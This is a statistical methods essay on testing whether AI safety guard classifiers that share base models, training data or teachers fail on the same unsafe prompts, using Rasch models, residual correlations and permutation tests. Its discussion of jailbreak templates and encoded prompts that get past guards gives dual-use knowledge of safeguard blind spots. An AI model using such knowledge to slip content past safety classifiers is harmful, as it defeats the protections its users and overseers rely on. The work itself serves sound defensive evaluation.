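Psychometricians use the term "differential item functioning" when an item is unusually hard for one group after accounting for overall differences between groups. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested for it in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* by comparing translations of the same questions. The item-by-lineage effect is differential item functioning with lineages as the groups.

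*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses a related model that doesn't require lineage labels. It extends the Rasch model by giving every language model and every item a position on a map, and the probability of a correct answer depends partly on the distance between them. Language models that are close together on the map tend to do well on the same items. An analyst could check whether guards of one lineage cluster, and the clusters might reveal undisclosed relationships. But guards could also cluster because they share a policy or a specialty.

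### How many lineages and members the model needs

The item-by-lineage model needs at least two lineages, because with only one, an item that is hard for that lineage can't be distinguished from an item that is hard in general. It also needs lineages with at least two members. If a lineage has a single guard that gives one verdict per item, a blind spot in the lineage looks the same as an independent mistake by the guard. Guards without relatives still help estimate the item effects.

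Two lineages with two guards each are therefore the minimum, and they provide little information about other lineages. In the earlier variant of the example, where a guard catches all or none of the prompts with a given disguise, one related pair's joint misses have a standard deviation of about 17. Averaging over eight pairs from eight different lineages reduces it to about 6. Four guards from one lineage form six pairs, but all six come from that lineage. An analyst who can include more guards should usually add lineages before adding a third or fourth guard to each.

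### Why unrelated guards can score below zero

The psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced the residual correlation in 1984 as Q3, a check for pairs of exam questions whose answers remain correlated after an IRT model has accounted for ability. Winsteps' *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*, from the documentation of a program for fitting Rasch models, notes that Q3 also works for pairs of respondents and mentions Yen's small upward adjustment of 1/(L − 1), where L is the number of items on the test. For pairs of guards, L becomes m, the number of guards on the panel.

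The adjustment is necessary because the analyst estimates difficulty from the same failures whose correlation is being measured. If the Rasch model has a freely fitted difficulty for every item, standard maximum-likelihood estimation makes the predicted number of failures on each item equal the actual number. The m residuals on the item then sum to zero, so if one guard's residual is positive, the others must be negative on average. If all guards have the same residual variance, the average correlation over all pairs is exactly −1/(m − 1).

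The table gives the expected residual correlations in the invented test set when each panel has two guards per lineage and the analyst estimates every item's difficulty from that panel.

| Guards on the panel | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.10 | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| 8 | 0.10 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| 20 | 0.19 | −0.07 | −0.05 |

With four guards, even the related pairs have a negative residual correlation, so comparing them with zero would wrongly suggest that lineage made no difference. Comparing them with unrelated pairs gives the right answer, because the bias lowers the residual covariance of every pair in these panels by the same amount. The difference between related and unrelated pairs is still 13.5 joint failures in each row.

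The bias differs between pairs if the lineages differ in size. Suppose five of eight guards share a lineage and the other three are unrelated to any other guard. The five related guards have more influence on the estimated difficulties, so the model attributes more of their shared failures to the items. In the invented test set, pairs within the large lineage and pairs among the three unrelated guards would both have 2.7 fewer joint failures than the model predicts, so comparing them would not reveal the lineage effect. An analyst can avoid this by fitting the item-by-lineage model, or by estimating difficulty for each pair from the same number of guards, all unrelated to both members of the pair.

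*Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions*, which used Q3 to find redundant questions about eye symptoms, treats a residual correlation more than 0.2 above the average of all pairs as a sign of dependence. The related pairs in the table are about 0.24 above the average for every panel size, so they would exceed the threshold. But this rule of thumb comes from simulations of other kinds of tests. It is safer to simulate failures from the fitted Rasch model, refit the model to them and recalculate the residual correlations, repeating this many times. The simulations have no lineage effect, so they give the range of values that estimation error and chance would produce on this panel.

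### Errors in the difficulty estimates

Taking difficulties from another source, such as a different panel, replaces the negative bias with a positive one, because any error in a prompt's difficulty shifts both guards' residuals in the same direction. For example, if the guards on the other panel happen to fail on a prompt unusually often, the model overestimates the prompt's difficulty for both guards in the pair, and both residuals are too low.

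An analyst could estimate each prompt's failure probability as the share of k other guards that fail on it. If all the guards are unrelated and equally able, the expected residual correlation between two guards is then 1/(k + 1) instead of zero. With five other guards, the correlation is 0.17, which amounts to 11.1 unexplained joint failures in the invented test set. A related pair would have 24.6, so the difference is again 13.5.

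Difficulty also stays in the residuals if the fitting method uses a penalty that pulls extreme estimates toward the average. Analysts often add this penalty because the Rasch model otherwise assigns infinite difficulty to an item that every guard fails. A strong penalty gives nearly all items the same difficulty, so the residual correlation is close to φ. The item-by-lineage model usually treats difficulties as draws from a distribution, so it does not need precise estimates for single items. That distribution is usually a bell curve, which would fit poorly if a safety test contained many easy prompts and a separate cluster of mislabeled ones.

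Difficulties estimated in one language may not apply in another. Dhar and colleagues fitted IRT models to the results of about 100 language models on two translated benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmark, which had 11 language versions, agreement between languages on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.54 for which questions were hardest and only 0.19 for which had the highest discrimination. When they refitted the IRT models to separate halves of the set of language models, the estimates within each language agreed well, so translation seems a more likely cause of the differences between languages than noise. An analyst testing guards on translated prompts should estimate difficulty separately for each language.

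Using a known feature of the items in place of estimated difficulty can leave most of the correlation unexplained. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, and adjusting for the size of the correct answer lowered it only to 0.69. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families, so an analyst who compared 0.69 with zero might have wrongly blamed shared lineage. Label errors were not the main source either. An audit found possible errors in 5.5% of the answers, and removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%. The remaining correlation may come from the questions themselves or from similar training text across families.

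### What happens when the null model includes difficulty

Jo and colleagues tested how much the choice of null model matters for language models. They used answers from 72 models to 14,042 questions on the Helm leaderboard and from 451 models to 11,994 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. They treated each combination of a question and an answer option as an item, which gave 56,168 items for the Helm data, so that the item response model could also account for which wrong answers were popular.

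Jo and colleagues compared four baselines. Two used the similarity scores of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues, neither of which adjusts for difficulty. The third, an item response theory (IRT) model in which every item had the same difficulty, left slightly more correlation than those two scores did. The fourth was the same IRT model with a separate difficulty for each item. It greatly reduced the residual correlations on both leaderboards, and some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The results were similar when they treated each whole question as one item.

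This is good evidence that much of the similarity reported by earlier studies could come from differences in item difficulty. It is weaker evidence that models' errors are otherwise independent, because Jo and colleagues estimated the difficulties from the same models whose correlations they measured. By the calculation above, the average residual correlation should be about −0.014 with 72 models and −0.002 with 451, however strongly the models' errors depend on each other. (These figures are approximate because their fitting method uses penalties and a normal curve instead of the logit.) Slightly negative values for some pairs are therefore expected, and the pairs that remain well above the others are more informative.

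Jo and colleagues also caution against concluding that the Helm models are independent. If nearly all the models on a panel share a weakness, it will appear as item difficulty in the IRT model. They explore this possibility in a second experiment by changing the panel.

### Why Goel and colleagues reached a different conclusion

Goel and colleagues had also checked whether question difficulty explains why more capable models make more similar mistakes, and concluded that it was not a significant confounder. This need not conflict with the finding of Jo and colleagues, who asked a different question: how much of the similarity between models comes from differences in difficulty.

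Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA similarity to models from other developers in its group. More accurate models had higher scores. These models get most of the easy questions right, so their mistakes are mainly on hard questions. If models tend to be more similar on hard questions, this alone could produce the trend. To test this, they grouped the questions by the share of models that answered them correctly and calculated the average similarity in each group. Similarity was about the same at every difficulty level, though slightly higher on the hardest questions.

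That result doesn't rule out Jo and colleagues' explanation. In the invented test set, the unrelated pair has a φ of zero on the easy prompts and on the hard prompts, but 0.35 on both together. To find out how much difficulty contributes, the analyst must compare the score within each group with the score on the full set, rather than compare the groups with one another.

Difficulty could produce the capability trend without showing up in this check. Suppose a multiple-choice test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Weak models answer 30% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones correctly, while strong models answer 90% and 50% correctly. If the models' errors are independent within each kind of question, two weak models have an error consistency of 0.01 on the whole test, and two strong ones have 0.19. The strong models look more alike only because difficulty affects their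 results more. Goel and colleagues could have missed this effect because they averaged over models of all capabilities at each level of difficulty. A stronger check would test whether capable models are still more similar to one another on equally difficult questions.

A small comparison in the same appendix bears more directly on lineage. Goel and colleagues compared two Falcon3 models, one a transformer and the other based on the Mamba architecture, with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar accuracy. Among base models, the Falcon3 pair had a CAPA of 0.06, while pairs from different families scored between 0.01 and 0.04. Among versions trained to follow instructions, the Falcon3 pair scored 0.11, but the Falcon3 transformer scored 0.17 with Llama and 0.16 with Mistral. Training on similar instruction data could explain why models from different families became more alike, although one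 family is too little evidence for a general conclusion.

### Topics and policy categories

A model with one difficulty per item assumes that, apart from differences in ability and discrimination, each item is equally hard for every guard. This assumption is doubtful for safety tests because guards differ in the harms their policies cover and the topics their developers concentrated on.

Suppose half of the 150 hard prompts are about fraud and half about violence. Half of the guards miss 80% of the fraud prompts and 20% of the violence prompts, and the other half do the reverse. Every prompt then has an average failure rate of 50%, so the IRT model assigns them all the same difficulty. Two guards with the same specialty have a residual correlation of 0.36 on these prompts, as high as that of the related pair in the original example, even if they share no base model, data or teacher.

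If the prompts have category labels, the analyst can add an effect for each combination of guard and category. Any item-by-lineage effect that remains must come from differences within categories. This suits a researcher who wants to separate inherited mistakes from differences in policy. But if a lineage is weak on fraud because its shared training data contained no fraud examples, the new term removes a real lineage effect. Analysts should therefore report the result with and without the term.

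An alternative is to let the data determine the categories by giving each guard several abilities instead of one, but these abilities can also absorb the lineage effect. When Jo and colleagues increased the number of abilities per model from 1 to 64, the residual correlations shrank toward zero. In their two-ability version, the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard formed two clusters that followed their contributors, families and development pipelines more closely than the subjects of the questions. Treating the second ability as a skill would have removed what appears to be an effect of shared origin.

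*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives another sign that families differ in ways a single ability estimate does not capture. After fitting a two-parameter model, it compares each language model's estimated ability with the average probability the model gave to correct answers. The models fall along several separate curves, one of which consists mostly of models derived from Mistral. The curves nearly merge if items with high discrimination get more weight in the average. But according to the article, the method for estimating ability forces this agreement, so it isn't evidence that the family differences have disappeared.

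### A simpler method for small panels

A company comparing five or ten guards may not have enough of them to fit any of these models reliably. It can instead group the items by how many other guards fail on them. For each pair, the analyst

1. sets aside the two guards and all their relatives,
2. counts how many of the remaining guards fail on each item, and groups items with the same count,
3. calculates the expected number of joint failures in each group by multiplying the two guards' failure counts there and dividing by the number of items in the group,
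4. subtracts the expected joint failures from the actual ones and adds up the differences over the groups.

In the invented test set, if the other guards all come from different lineages, this gives the following results.

| Other guards used to group items | Excess joint failures, unrelated pair | Excess joint failures, related pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 77.3 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 27.8 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 18.3 |

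Three other guards remove more than three quarters of the unrelated pair's excess, and seven remove more than 90%. Some excess remains because the groups mix some easy prompts with hard ones, and some hard prompts with mislabeled ones. As with the other methods, the difference between related and unrelated pairs stays at 13.5.

When counting how many guards failed on each item, the analyst must leave out the pair being compared. If guard A is the only one on the panel that fails on an item, guard B cannot have failed, so grouping items by the total number of failures would bring back the negative bias. Leaving out the pair's relatives as well keeps the count from absorbing the lineage effect. The number of other guards should be the same for every pair, because a pair with more of them gets a better adjustment, which alone would make it look less correlated. Groups with very few items mostly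 add noise, so the analyst can reasonably merge neighboring counts, provided the same counts are merged for related and unrelated pairs.

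## Choosing classifiers and items so that lineage can be told from difficulty

An item response model estimates item difficulty from the responses of the classifiers on the panel. If every guard on the panel misses a prompt because they all descend from one base model, the fitted model assigns the prompt a high difficulty. A prompt that is hard regardless of lineage would produce the same failure table, so no analysis of the table can distinguish the two causes. The analyst has to choose guards and items that can distinguish them before collecting any data.

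### A small panel worked by hand

Suppose guards A1, A2 and A3 share one base model and B1, B2 and B3 share another. All six label the same 20 unsafe prompts, and each misses five.

| Number of prompts | Missed by | Predicted miss rate, A guards only | Predicted miss rate, all six guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No guard | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | All six guards | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A1, A2 and A3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | B1, B2 and B3 | 0 | 1/2 |
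| 3 | One A guard, different each time | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | One B guard, different each time | 0 | 1/6 |

Because the guards have equal failure rates, the Rasch model's predicted miss rate for a prompt is the share of the panel that misses it. A1 and A2 miss four prompts in common, which gives a φ of 0.73. If the analyst runs only the three A guards, the predicted miss rate on those four prompts is 1, so the residuals there are zero. The residual correlation of A1 and A2 is then −0.5. The average residual correlation among any three equally able guards would also be −0.5, however much they had in common.

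With all six guards on the panel, the predicted miss rate on the A family's two blind spots falls to one half. The residual correlation between A1 and A2 rises to 0.45, while that between A1 and B1 is −0.64. Related pairs fail together on two more items than unrelated pairs do, which matches the number of blind spots in each family.

The two prompts that all six guards miss still have residuals of zero. They may be hard for any guard, or both base models may have the same gap. The analyst could find out only by adding a guard that catches them.

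### Adding other kinds of model

Jo and colleagues found the same pattern with real models in their second experiment. They kept the same null model, with one ability per model and one difficulty per item, and changed only the panel. When they analyzed just the OpenAI models on the Helm leaderboard, the residual correlations looked like noise. As they added models from other developers, positive correlations appeared among the OpenAI models, although those models' answers had not changed.

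They repeated the experiment on ACSIncome, a task in which models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. This let them control how the models differed. They trained 40 random forests (each combining many decision trees), 2 logistic regressions and 15 small neural networks. The forests showed no excess correlation when analyzed alone, but did once the panel included the other kinds of model. With a uniform panel, the null model estimated many items to be very easy or very hard, and these estimates spread out as the panel became more varied.

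The negative bias explained in the previous section causes part of the disappearance. It puts the average for 40 forests analyzed alone at about −0.03, so the lack of a positive average in a panel from one family is not evidence of independence.

The last step of the ACSIncome experiment should be interpreted more cautiously. Jo and colleagues added 25 artificial models, each with the same chance of success on every item. Such models make the items look more equal in difficulty than they are for real models, so residual correlations among the real models can rise even if they share nothing except difficulty. Adding guards that answer nearly at random to a panel would similarly make competent guards look related, so the other guards on a panel should be competent as well as different.

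### Why a flexible null model removes all correlation

The choice of null model matters as much as the choice of panel. Jo and colleagues prove that some null model of independence fits any set of results perfectly. Let yⱼ be 1 if guard j fails on an item and 0 otherwise. For any distribution P of failure patterns across m guards, there is a distribution H of failure probabilities such that

P(y₁, …, yₘ) = ∫ ∏ⱼ pⱼ^yⱼ (1 − pⱼ)^(1 − yⱼ) dH(p₁, …, pₘ).

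Inside the integral, the guards fail independently. The proof sets each guard's failure probability on an item to 1 if it failed and 0 if it did not. For example, if A1 and A2 failed and B1 did not, their probabilities are 1, 1 and 0. With m guards, the proof needs at most 2ᵐ such combinations, one for each possible pattern of failures.

Practical null models fall between this extreme and a model with no item difficulty. Jo and colleagues consider a sequence in which each null model includes the previous one as a special case, such as IRT models with one, two or more abilities per guard. The distance between the data and the best-fitting null model never grows along such a sequence. If it shrinks to zero, so does the average product of any two guards' residuals. An analyst who keeps adding abilities until the correlation disappears therefore learns little about lineage. Jo and colleagues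 advise deciding in advance, on theoretical grounds, what the null model may account for, and then reporting results under several reasonable null models.

Another of their theorems explains why a varied panel helps. If the guards and items are too similar, very different abilities and difficulties can produce almost the same predictions. Suppose an alternative set of estimates gives predictions that differ from the fitted ones by at most ε in total (the square root of the summed squared differences). Then, close to the fitted solution, its distance from estimates that give exactly the fitted predictions is at most

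C·ε/√h,

where C is a constant and h measures how widely the guards and items vary in the direction in which they vary least. Making h four times as large halves this bound.

However, h measures variation in the fitted abilities and difficulties, not in ancestry. A panel of weak and strong guards that all descend from one base model can have a large h. Its difficulty estimates would be stable, but items that are hard only for that family would still be rated as hard in general. There is reason to vary both the strengths of the guards (from the theorem) and their origins (from the worked example).

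### Whether the Hugging Face clusters show shared origin

In the two-ability model of Jo and colleagues, the Helm models lay along one line that followed overall accuracy, while the Hugging Face models formed the two clusters described earlier. These clusters seemed to follow the models' origins rather than the subjects of the questions. Jo and colleagues concluded that the second ability reflected the models' origins and did not belong in the null model.

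The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because the comparison between clusters and provenance relied on inspecting plots, and specialization by subject is only one of the alternative explanations. Models can also differ in habits unrelated to a question's content. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined the answers of 24 language models to 500 multiple-choice questions and found that, after accounting for one overall skill, the largest remaining pattern came from the models' preferences for certain answer letters.

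Ali showed this by having each model answer every question four times, with the options moved to different letters. The pattern followed the letter of the correct answer, with a correlation of 0.60 to 0.64. The correlation for the question itself was −0.06 to 0.16, whereas a pattern caused by missing knowledge would have stayed with the question. Llama-3.2-1B alone accounted for much of the pattern, because it chose "A" in 81% of its replies to the original questions.

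Ali then counted a model as correct on a question only if it answered all four versions correctly. A small, borderline significant excess correlation remained, but it disappeared when the panel included only one model from each closely related group. Of all 276 pairs, the two with the highest residual correlations were Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. This gives some support to Jo and colleagues' view that shared origin affects error correlation, although Ali identified these pairs after seeing the data.

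Fine-tuned models may inherit a preference for certain multiple-choice letters from their base model, which would make errors cluster by family even if the models shared no gap in knowledge. Guards don't choose among letters, but they may share other habits, such as answering "safe" whenever a prompt is very long or oddly formatted. An analyst can present each prompt in several formats and check whether the joint failures depend on the format. If they do, shared lineage may still be the cause, but the guards are failing because of a habit rather than because they can't recognize a kind of harm.

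### Recording ancestry

The analyst should record the base model, training data and teacher separately, because a guard can share its base model with some guards and its training data or teacher with others. The table lists all three for five guards described earlier.

| Guard | Base model | Training prompts | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 | Anthropic's harmlessness data | Meta's red team |
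| Aegis-Guard | Llama Guard | Anthropic's harmlessness data | Human annotators |
| WildGuard | Mistral | Several sources, including Anthropic's data | Partly GPT-4 and OpenAI's moderation service |
| PolyGuard (Qwen version) | Qwen-2.5 | Translations of WildGuard's data, real conversations | Llama Guard 3, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B |
| ReasoningShield | Llama-3.2 | AIR-Bench, SALAD-Bench and Alpaca | Qwen2.5, Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3 and people |

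A single "lineage" column would miss part of ReasoningShield's ancestry. Its base model is from the same family as Meta's guards, but its teachers come from three other families. Li and colleagues also used one of those teachers, a Qwen model, to resolve overlapping harm categories and remove low-quality training examples. PolyGuard shares no base model, training data or teacher with ReasoningShield, but its base model is also from the Qwen family. If the two guards misclassify the same item, the error may have come from Qwen models, through PolyGuard's base model and ReasoningShield's labels.

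Since guards' ancestries overlap, it is better to describe each pair than to sort guards into separate lineages. The analyst records whether the two guards share a base model, training data or a teacher, and whether one guard's teacher is related to the other's base model, answering each question "yes", "no", "partly" or "unknown". Kim and colleagues similarly coded developer and architecture separately. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6 points, with the other characteristics in their regression held constant.

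Pairs of classifiers with unknown ancestry should not be assumed to be unrelated. The analyst can run the analysis three times, leaving these pairs out, counting them as related, and counting them as unrelated. If the lineage effect appears in all three versions, undisclosed training data are unlikely to have produced it.

Researchers are also developing ways to detect undisclosed training data. *idSCD* (2026) reports that text datasets leave characteristic patterns in the models trained on them. In a controlled experiment, these patterns identified which dataset accounted for a change in a model. But the experiment required a second model trained without that dataset, which a buyer of a commercial guard won't have. An analyst who infers ancestry from a guard's behavior should use different prompts from those in the main test. Otherwise, guards would be classed as related because they fail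 together, and the finding that related guards fail together would be circular.

### How many guards remain after leaving out relatives

The grouping method of the previous section leaves a pair and all its relatives out of the difficulty estimate, which limits which panels are usable. With ten guards from five lineages, two in each, eight guards remain to estimate difficulty for a related pair and six for an unrelated pair. The analyst can use six in both cases. With ten guards from two lineages, five in each, five remain for a related pair and none for an unrelated pair.

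Overlapping ancestries further reduce the number of usable guards. If WildGuard is in the pair, the analyst should leave out PolyGuard, which was trained on WildGuard's prompts, and probably also the guards that share Anthropic's data. Drawing up the ancestry table before running any guard shows whether enough will remain.

### Measuring difficulty outside the panel

The analyst can estimate difficulty from evidence outside the panel, such as how often people misjudge an item or how much annotators disagree about it. These measures don't depend on the guards' results, so a blind spot the guards share can't be counted as item difficulty. They can be used even when all the guards belong to one family.

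The main weakness of human error rates as a measure of difficulty is that people and classifiers find different items hard. Few people can read Base64 by eye, but a guard may have learned to. Conversely, a guard may miss a threat that any adult would recognize, because it contains a spelling no guard has seen. Adjusting for human error rates would leave this second kind of difficulty in the residuals of every pair of classifiers, related or not.

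Suppose people struggle with 75 of the 150 hard prompts and 75 of the 800 easy ones among the 950 correctly labeled prompts in the invented test set. The analyst splits the prompts by whether people struggled with them and calculates the expected joint misses in each group. An unrelated pair of classifiers still has 24.3 more joint misses than expected, compared with 29.1 without the split, so a measure that finds half of the hard prompts removes only about a sixth of the excess.

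Annotator disagreement mostly measures ambiguity. A harmful request hidden in a story can be hard for guards even if every annotator recognizes it. Published datasets may also exclude the most disputed items. Li and colleagues, for example, had three experts label each ReasoningShield test item and dropped those on which no two agreed.

A difficulty measure closer to how AI systems behave can remove more of the association between classifiers' errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how readily an unprotected chat model produced each harmful behavior. This removed 71% of the association among pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard classifier, but only about half as much on a second chat model. A chat model may also share ancestry with the guards, in which case its failures can reflect the same blind spots, so the analyst should record the base model and training data of both.

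Adjusting for difficulty estimated from the panel tends to remove too much correlation, while adjusting for outside measures of difficulty tends to remove too little. Using both gives a rough range for the lineage effect in a single pair. If the panel contains suitable unrelated pairs, the difference between them and related pairs is still the better estimate of that effect.

### Items chosen because one model failed them

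Developers often build difficult test sets by searching for prompts that an existing model gets wrong. Related models are likely to get the same prompts wrong, so selecting prompts this way creates or exaggerates a lineage effect.

In the invented test set, guard A1 misses 91 of the 950 correctly labeled prompts on average. Suppose a developer publishes only those 91 as a new test. Another guard from lineage A would miss 51 of them, or 56%, and a guard from a different lineage would miss 38, or 42%. A buyer using the new test would conclude that lineage A produces weaker guards, even though all these guards have the same failure rate on the full set.

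Selection distorts joint failures more. Two other guards from lineage A would both miss about 39 of the 91 prompts. Two guards from lineage B would both miss about 26, and an unrelated pair with no member from lineage A would both miss about 19. The gap between related and unrelated pairs is therefore 20 joint misses for lineage A and 7 for lineage B, although the two lineages' blind spots are the same size.

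The distortion may be smaller in practice if the chosen prompts defeat nearly every model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested chat models with prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's safety training. For each model, they chose the 10% of these prompts that it refused least often. To avoid counting chance failures, they used half of the model's responses to choose the prompts and the other half to measure its failure rate. A second model built on the same base failed to refuse the chosen prompts 99.4% as often as the first. The figure was 93.1% for models whose bases were trained separately on the same data, and 91.9% for models whose bases were trained on different data.

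Choosing items on which models disagree causes the opposite problem. Li and colleagues trained ReasoningShield in its second stage on examples where its three teachers disagreed. If someone held out some of these examples as a test set, guards trained on labels from different teachers would tend to fail on different items, because the selection removed the items to which all three teachers gave the same wrong label.

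The best solution is to choose items without running any model, for example by sampling at random from each kind of harm and each kind of disguise. If that yields too few failures, the analyst can select items misclassified by a model unrelated to any guard on the panel. An existing test set is usable if its documentation names the models used to select the items, because the analyst can then exclude those models and related ones from the comparison.

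### Training classifiers for the purpose

Existing guards differ in many ways at once, so a stronger design is to train new ones and vary the base model and the training data independently. For example, fine-tuning three base models on each of three safety datasets, with two random seeds per combination, produces 18 guards and 153 pairs.

| Base model | Training data | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
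| Same | Same | 9 |
| Same | Different | 36 |
| Different | Same | 36 |
| Different | Different | 72 |

After the laboratory sets the thresholds to equalize failure rates, the effect of the base model is the joint failure rate of pairs that share only the base, minus that of pairs that share neither base nor data. The effect of the data is the same difference for pairs that share only the data. To separate the effect of the teacher from that of the prompts, the laboratory can have two teachers label the same prompts and train guards on each set of labels. The experiment includes only three base models, so the large number of pairs should not give false confidence.

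Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) ran early experiments of this kind in *Picking on the Same Person*, but varied data and base model in separate ones. They trained models for different tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance, and counted how often every model failed on the same person. Models trained on data from the same people usually had more such failures than models trained on separate samples, even though the two groups' error rates were nearly the same. The difference shrank as the training samples grew.

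Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. Image classifiers built on the general-purpose model CLIP shared fewer failures than classifiers trained from scratch on a collection of celebrity photographs. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the classifiers trained from scratch had learned the peculiarities of that collection. In both their image and text experiments, classifiers made by training only a final layer on an unchanged base model shared more failures than fully fine-tuned ones. How much a guard inherits from its base model may therefore depend on how its developers fine-tuned it, so the ancestry table should also record the fine-tuning method.

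Classifiers' errors can be almost uncorrelated if developers make the classifiers different enough. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) reports uncorrelated errors between models trained with different objectives on different large datasets, but since both changed together, the result doesn't show which mattered. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) describes classifiers that were trained on separate data and used separate features of each item. Their error covariance was around 0.01, compared with the 0.24 that identical classifiers with 60% accuracy would have. Developers can't easily give guards separate features, because all guards read the same prompt.

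Chang and colleagues ran the largest experiment. They started with small language models, of 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 collections of text, with three base models per collection that differed in random seed. Each base model received the same safety training twice, again with different seeds, which produced 150 chat models. Chang and colleagues collected 20 responses from each chat model to each of 3,212 prompts, calculated how often the model failed to refuse each prompt, and correlated these rates between models, correcting for sampling noise.

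| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining text, but separate base models | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Sharing a base model added 0.173 to the correlation, while sharing only the pretraining text added 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 collections. The increase from sharing a base model was about the same, at 0.178, when the researchers replaced the safety data for one group of base models. The pretraining text accounted for about half of the differences in overall failure rate, but the particular training run mattered more for which prompts a model failed on.

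Much of the correlation of 0.779 presumably comes from difficulty, since some prompts work on almost any model. But the models in those pairs also had the same architecture, size and safety data, so some of it comes from shared lineage. Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts built from 300 harmful requests and 91 attack templates. For each model, they subtracted the average effect of each request and each template to remove part of the shared difficulty. The gap between models with the same base and models that shared only pretraining text rose from 0.210 to 0.525, so the difficulty of particular requests or templates does not fully explain it.

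An automated judge labeled each response as a refusal or not, so the labels may be noisy. Models with the same base often give nearly identical responses, so the judge may make the same mistakes on them. On a sample of 1,200 responses from four models, the gap was 0.203 with the judge's labels and 0.156 with labels from two of the researchers. The confidence interval with the human labels was wide, from 0.036 to 0.294, but excluded zero.

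These results suggest recording the exact base model in the ancestry table, not just its family, because two guards built on separately trained models from one company may have much less in common than two built on the same model. The results also suggest that behavior can reveal a shared base. A model's failure rates on all the prompts always identified the other model with the same base among the 75 bases, and its failure rates on a random set of 50 prompts did so 98% of the time. It is less clear whether this would work for guards with different safety data, because the models here had received the same safety training.

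*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a smaller comparison for models that judge other models' answers. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model, with the same procedure but different seeds, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. This is in the same direction as the findings of Chang and colleagues, but there was only one such pair, and the two judges shared training data as well as a base model.

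None of these experiments fully separates the effect of the base model from the effect of the safety data in guard models. Chang and colleagues come closest, but they studied chat models' refusals and compared models with the same safety data. A buyer more often faces two guards with the same base model and different safety data, which is the second row of the proposed design.

### Origins shared by the whole panel

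Even a well-chosen panel may have one ancestor in common, because developers of large language models all draw on text from the public web. Suppose the difficulty of item i is

bᵢ = dᵢ + sᵢ,

where dᵢ is its difficulty for any classifier and sᵢ is the extra difficulty caused by a gap in the text that all the guards' base models learned from. The failure table depends only on the sum. Adding any amount to dᵢ and subtracting it from sᵢ leaves every prediction unchanged, so more items or more guards of the same general origin can't separate the two.

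Chang and colleagues' experiment does not remove this limit. Their collections differ in source, filtering and mixture, but two of them can still contain much of the same text. The small effect of changing collections therefore doesn't show that pretraining text hardly matters.

High error correlations between models from different developers aren't enough to tell shared lineage from item difficulty either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and the article proposes overlapping web text as one of several explanations. But it defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so their errors would be correlated even if their forecasts were unrelated. If half of the events occur, two forecasters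 who independently pick numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75.

To learn anything about sᵢ, the analyst needs a classifier that doesn't share the guards' common origin. This could be a classifier trained from scratch on labeled safety data, or a program that decodes text and searches it for dangerous terms. Either would probably be weaker than a modern guard overall, so its successes would be more informative than its failures. If it correctly flags a prompt that every guard misses, without flagging most harmless prompts of the same form, the prompt isn't hard for every kind of classifier. The guards could have missed it because of their common training text or because of something else they share, such as their architecture.

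## Testing whether the remaining correlation follows lineage

Even after an analyst has corrected the labels and adjusted for difficulty, some pairs of guards will fail together more often than predicted. To test whether these are mostly related pairs, the analyst compares the average excess of joint failures in related pairs with that in unrelated pairs, then works out how large a difference could arise by chance from the choice of items or guards.

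### The test step by step

The analyst

1. corrects the labels, separates items labeled safe from items labeled unsafe, and chooses thresholds at which all guards have the same failure rate,
2. calculates each pair's excess joint failures, for example with the grouping method for small panels,
3. averages the excess within each lineage, averages the results over lineages, and subtracts the average for unrelated pairs,
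4. repeats the calculation on resampled items, or groups of related items, to get a confidence interval,
5. repeats it with shuffled lineage labels to get a p-value.

Averaging within each lineage first keeps the largest lineage from dominating, because six guards form 15 pairs and two guards form only one.

The interval from step 4 applies only to the guards on the panel. It shows how much the difference would vary if the analyst had drawn other items of the same kind, but it can't show that lineage caused the difference. Any two pairs of guards differ in some respect, so with a million items, the interval for the difference between one related pair and one unrelated pair would almost always exclude zero, even if lineage had no effect.

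### Shuffling the lineage labels

To test lineage, the analyst keeps the failure table fixed, randomly reassigns the lineage labels among the guards, and recalculates the difference. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original, that give a difference at least as large as the original difference. Ecologists use the same idea in the Mantel test, which compares two tables of distances.

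The permutation test must shuffle lineage labels among guards rather than among pairs of guards. Ten guards form 45 pairs, and if one guard misses every encoded prompt, this affects all nine of its pairs. A test that shuffles "related" and "unrelated" among the 45 pairs treats those nine as separate pieces of evidence, so its p-value will often be too small.

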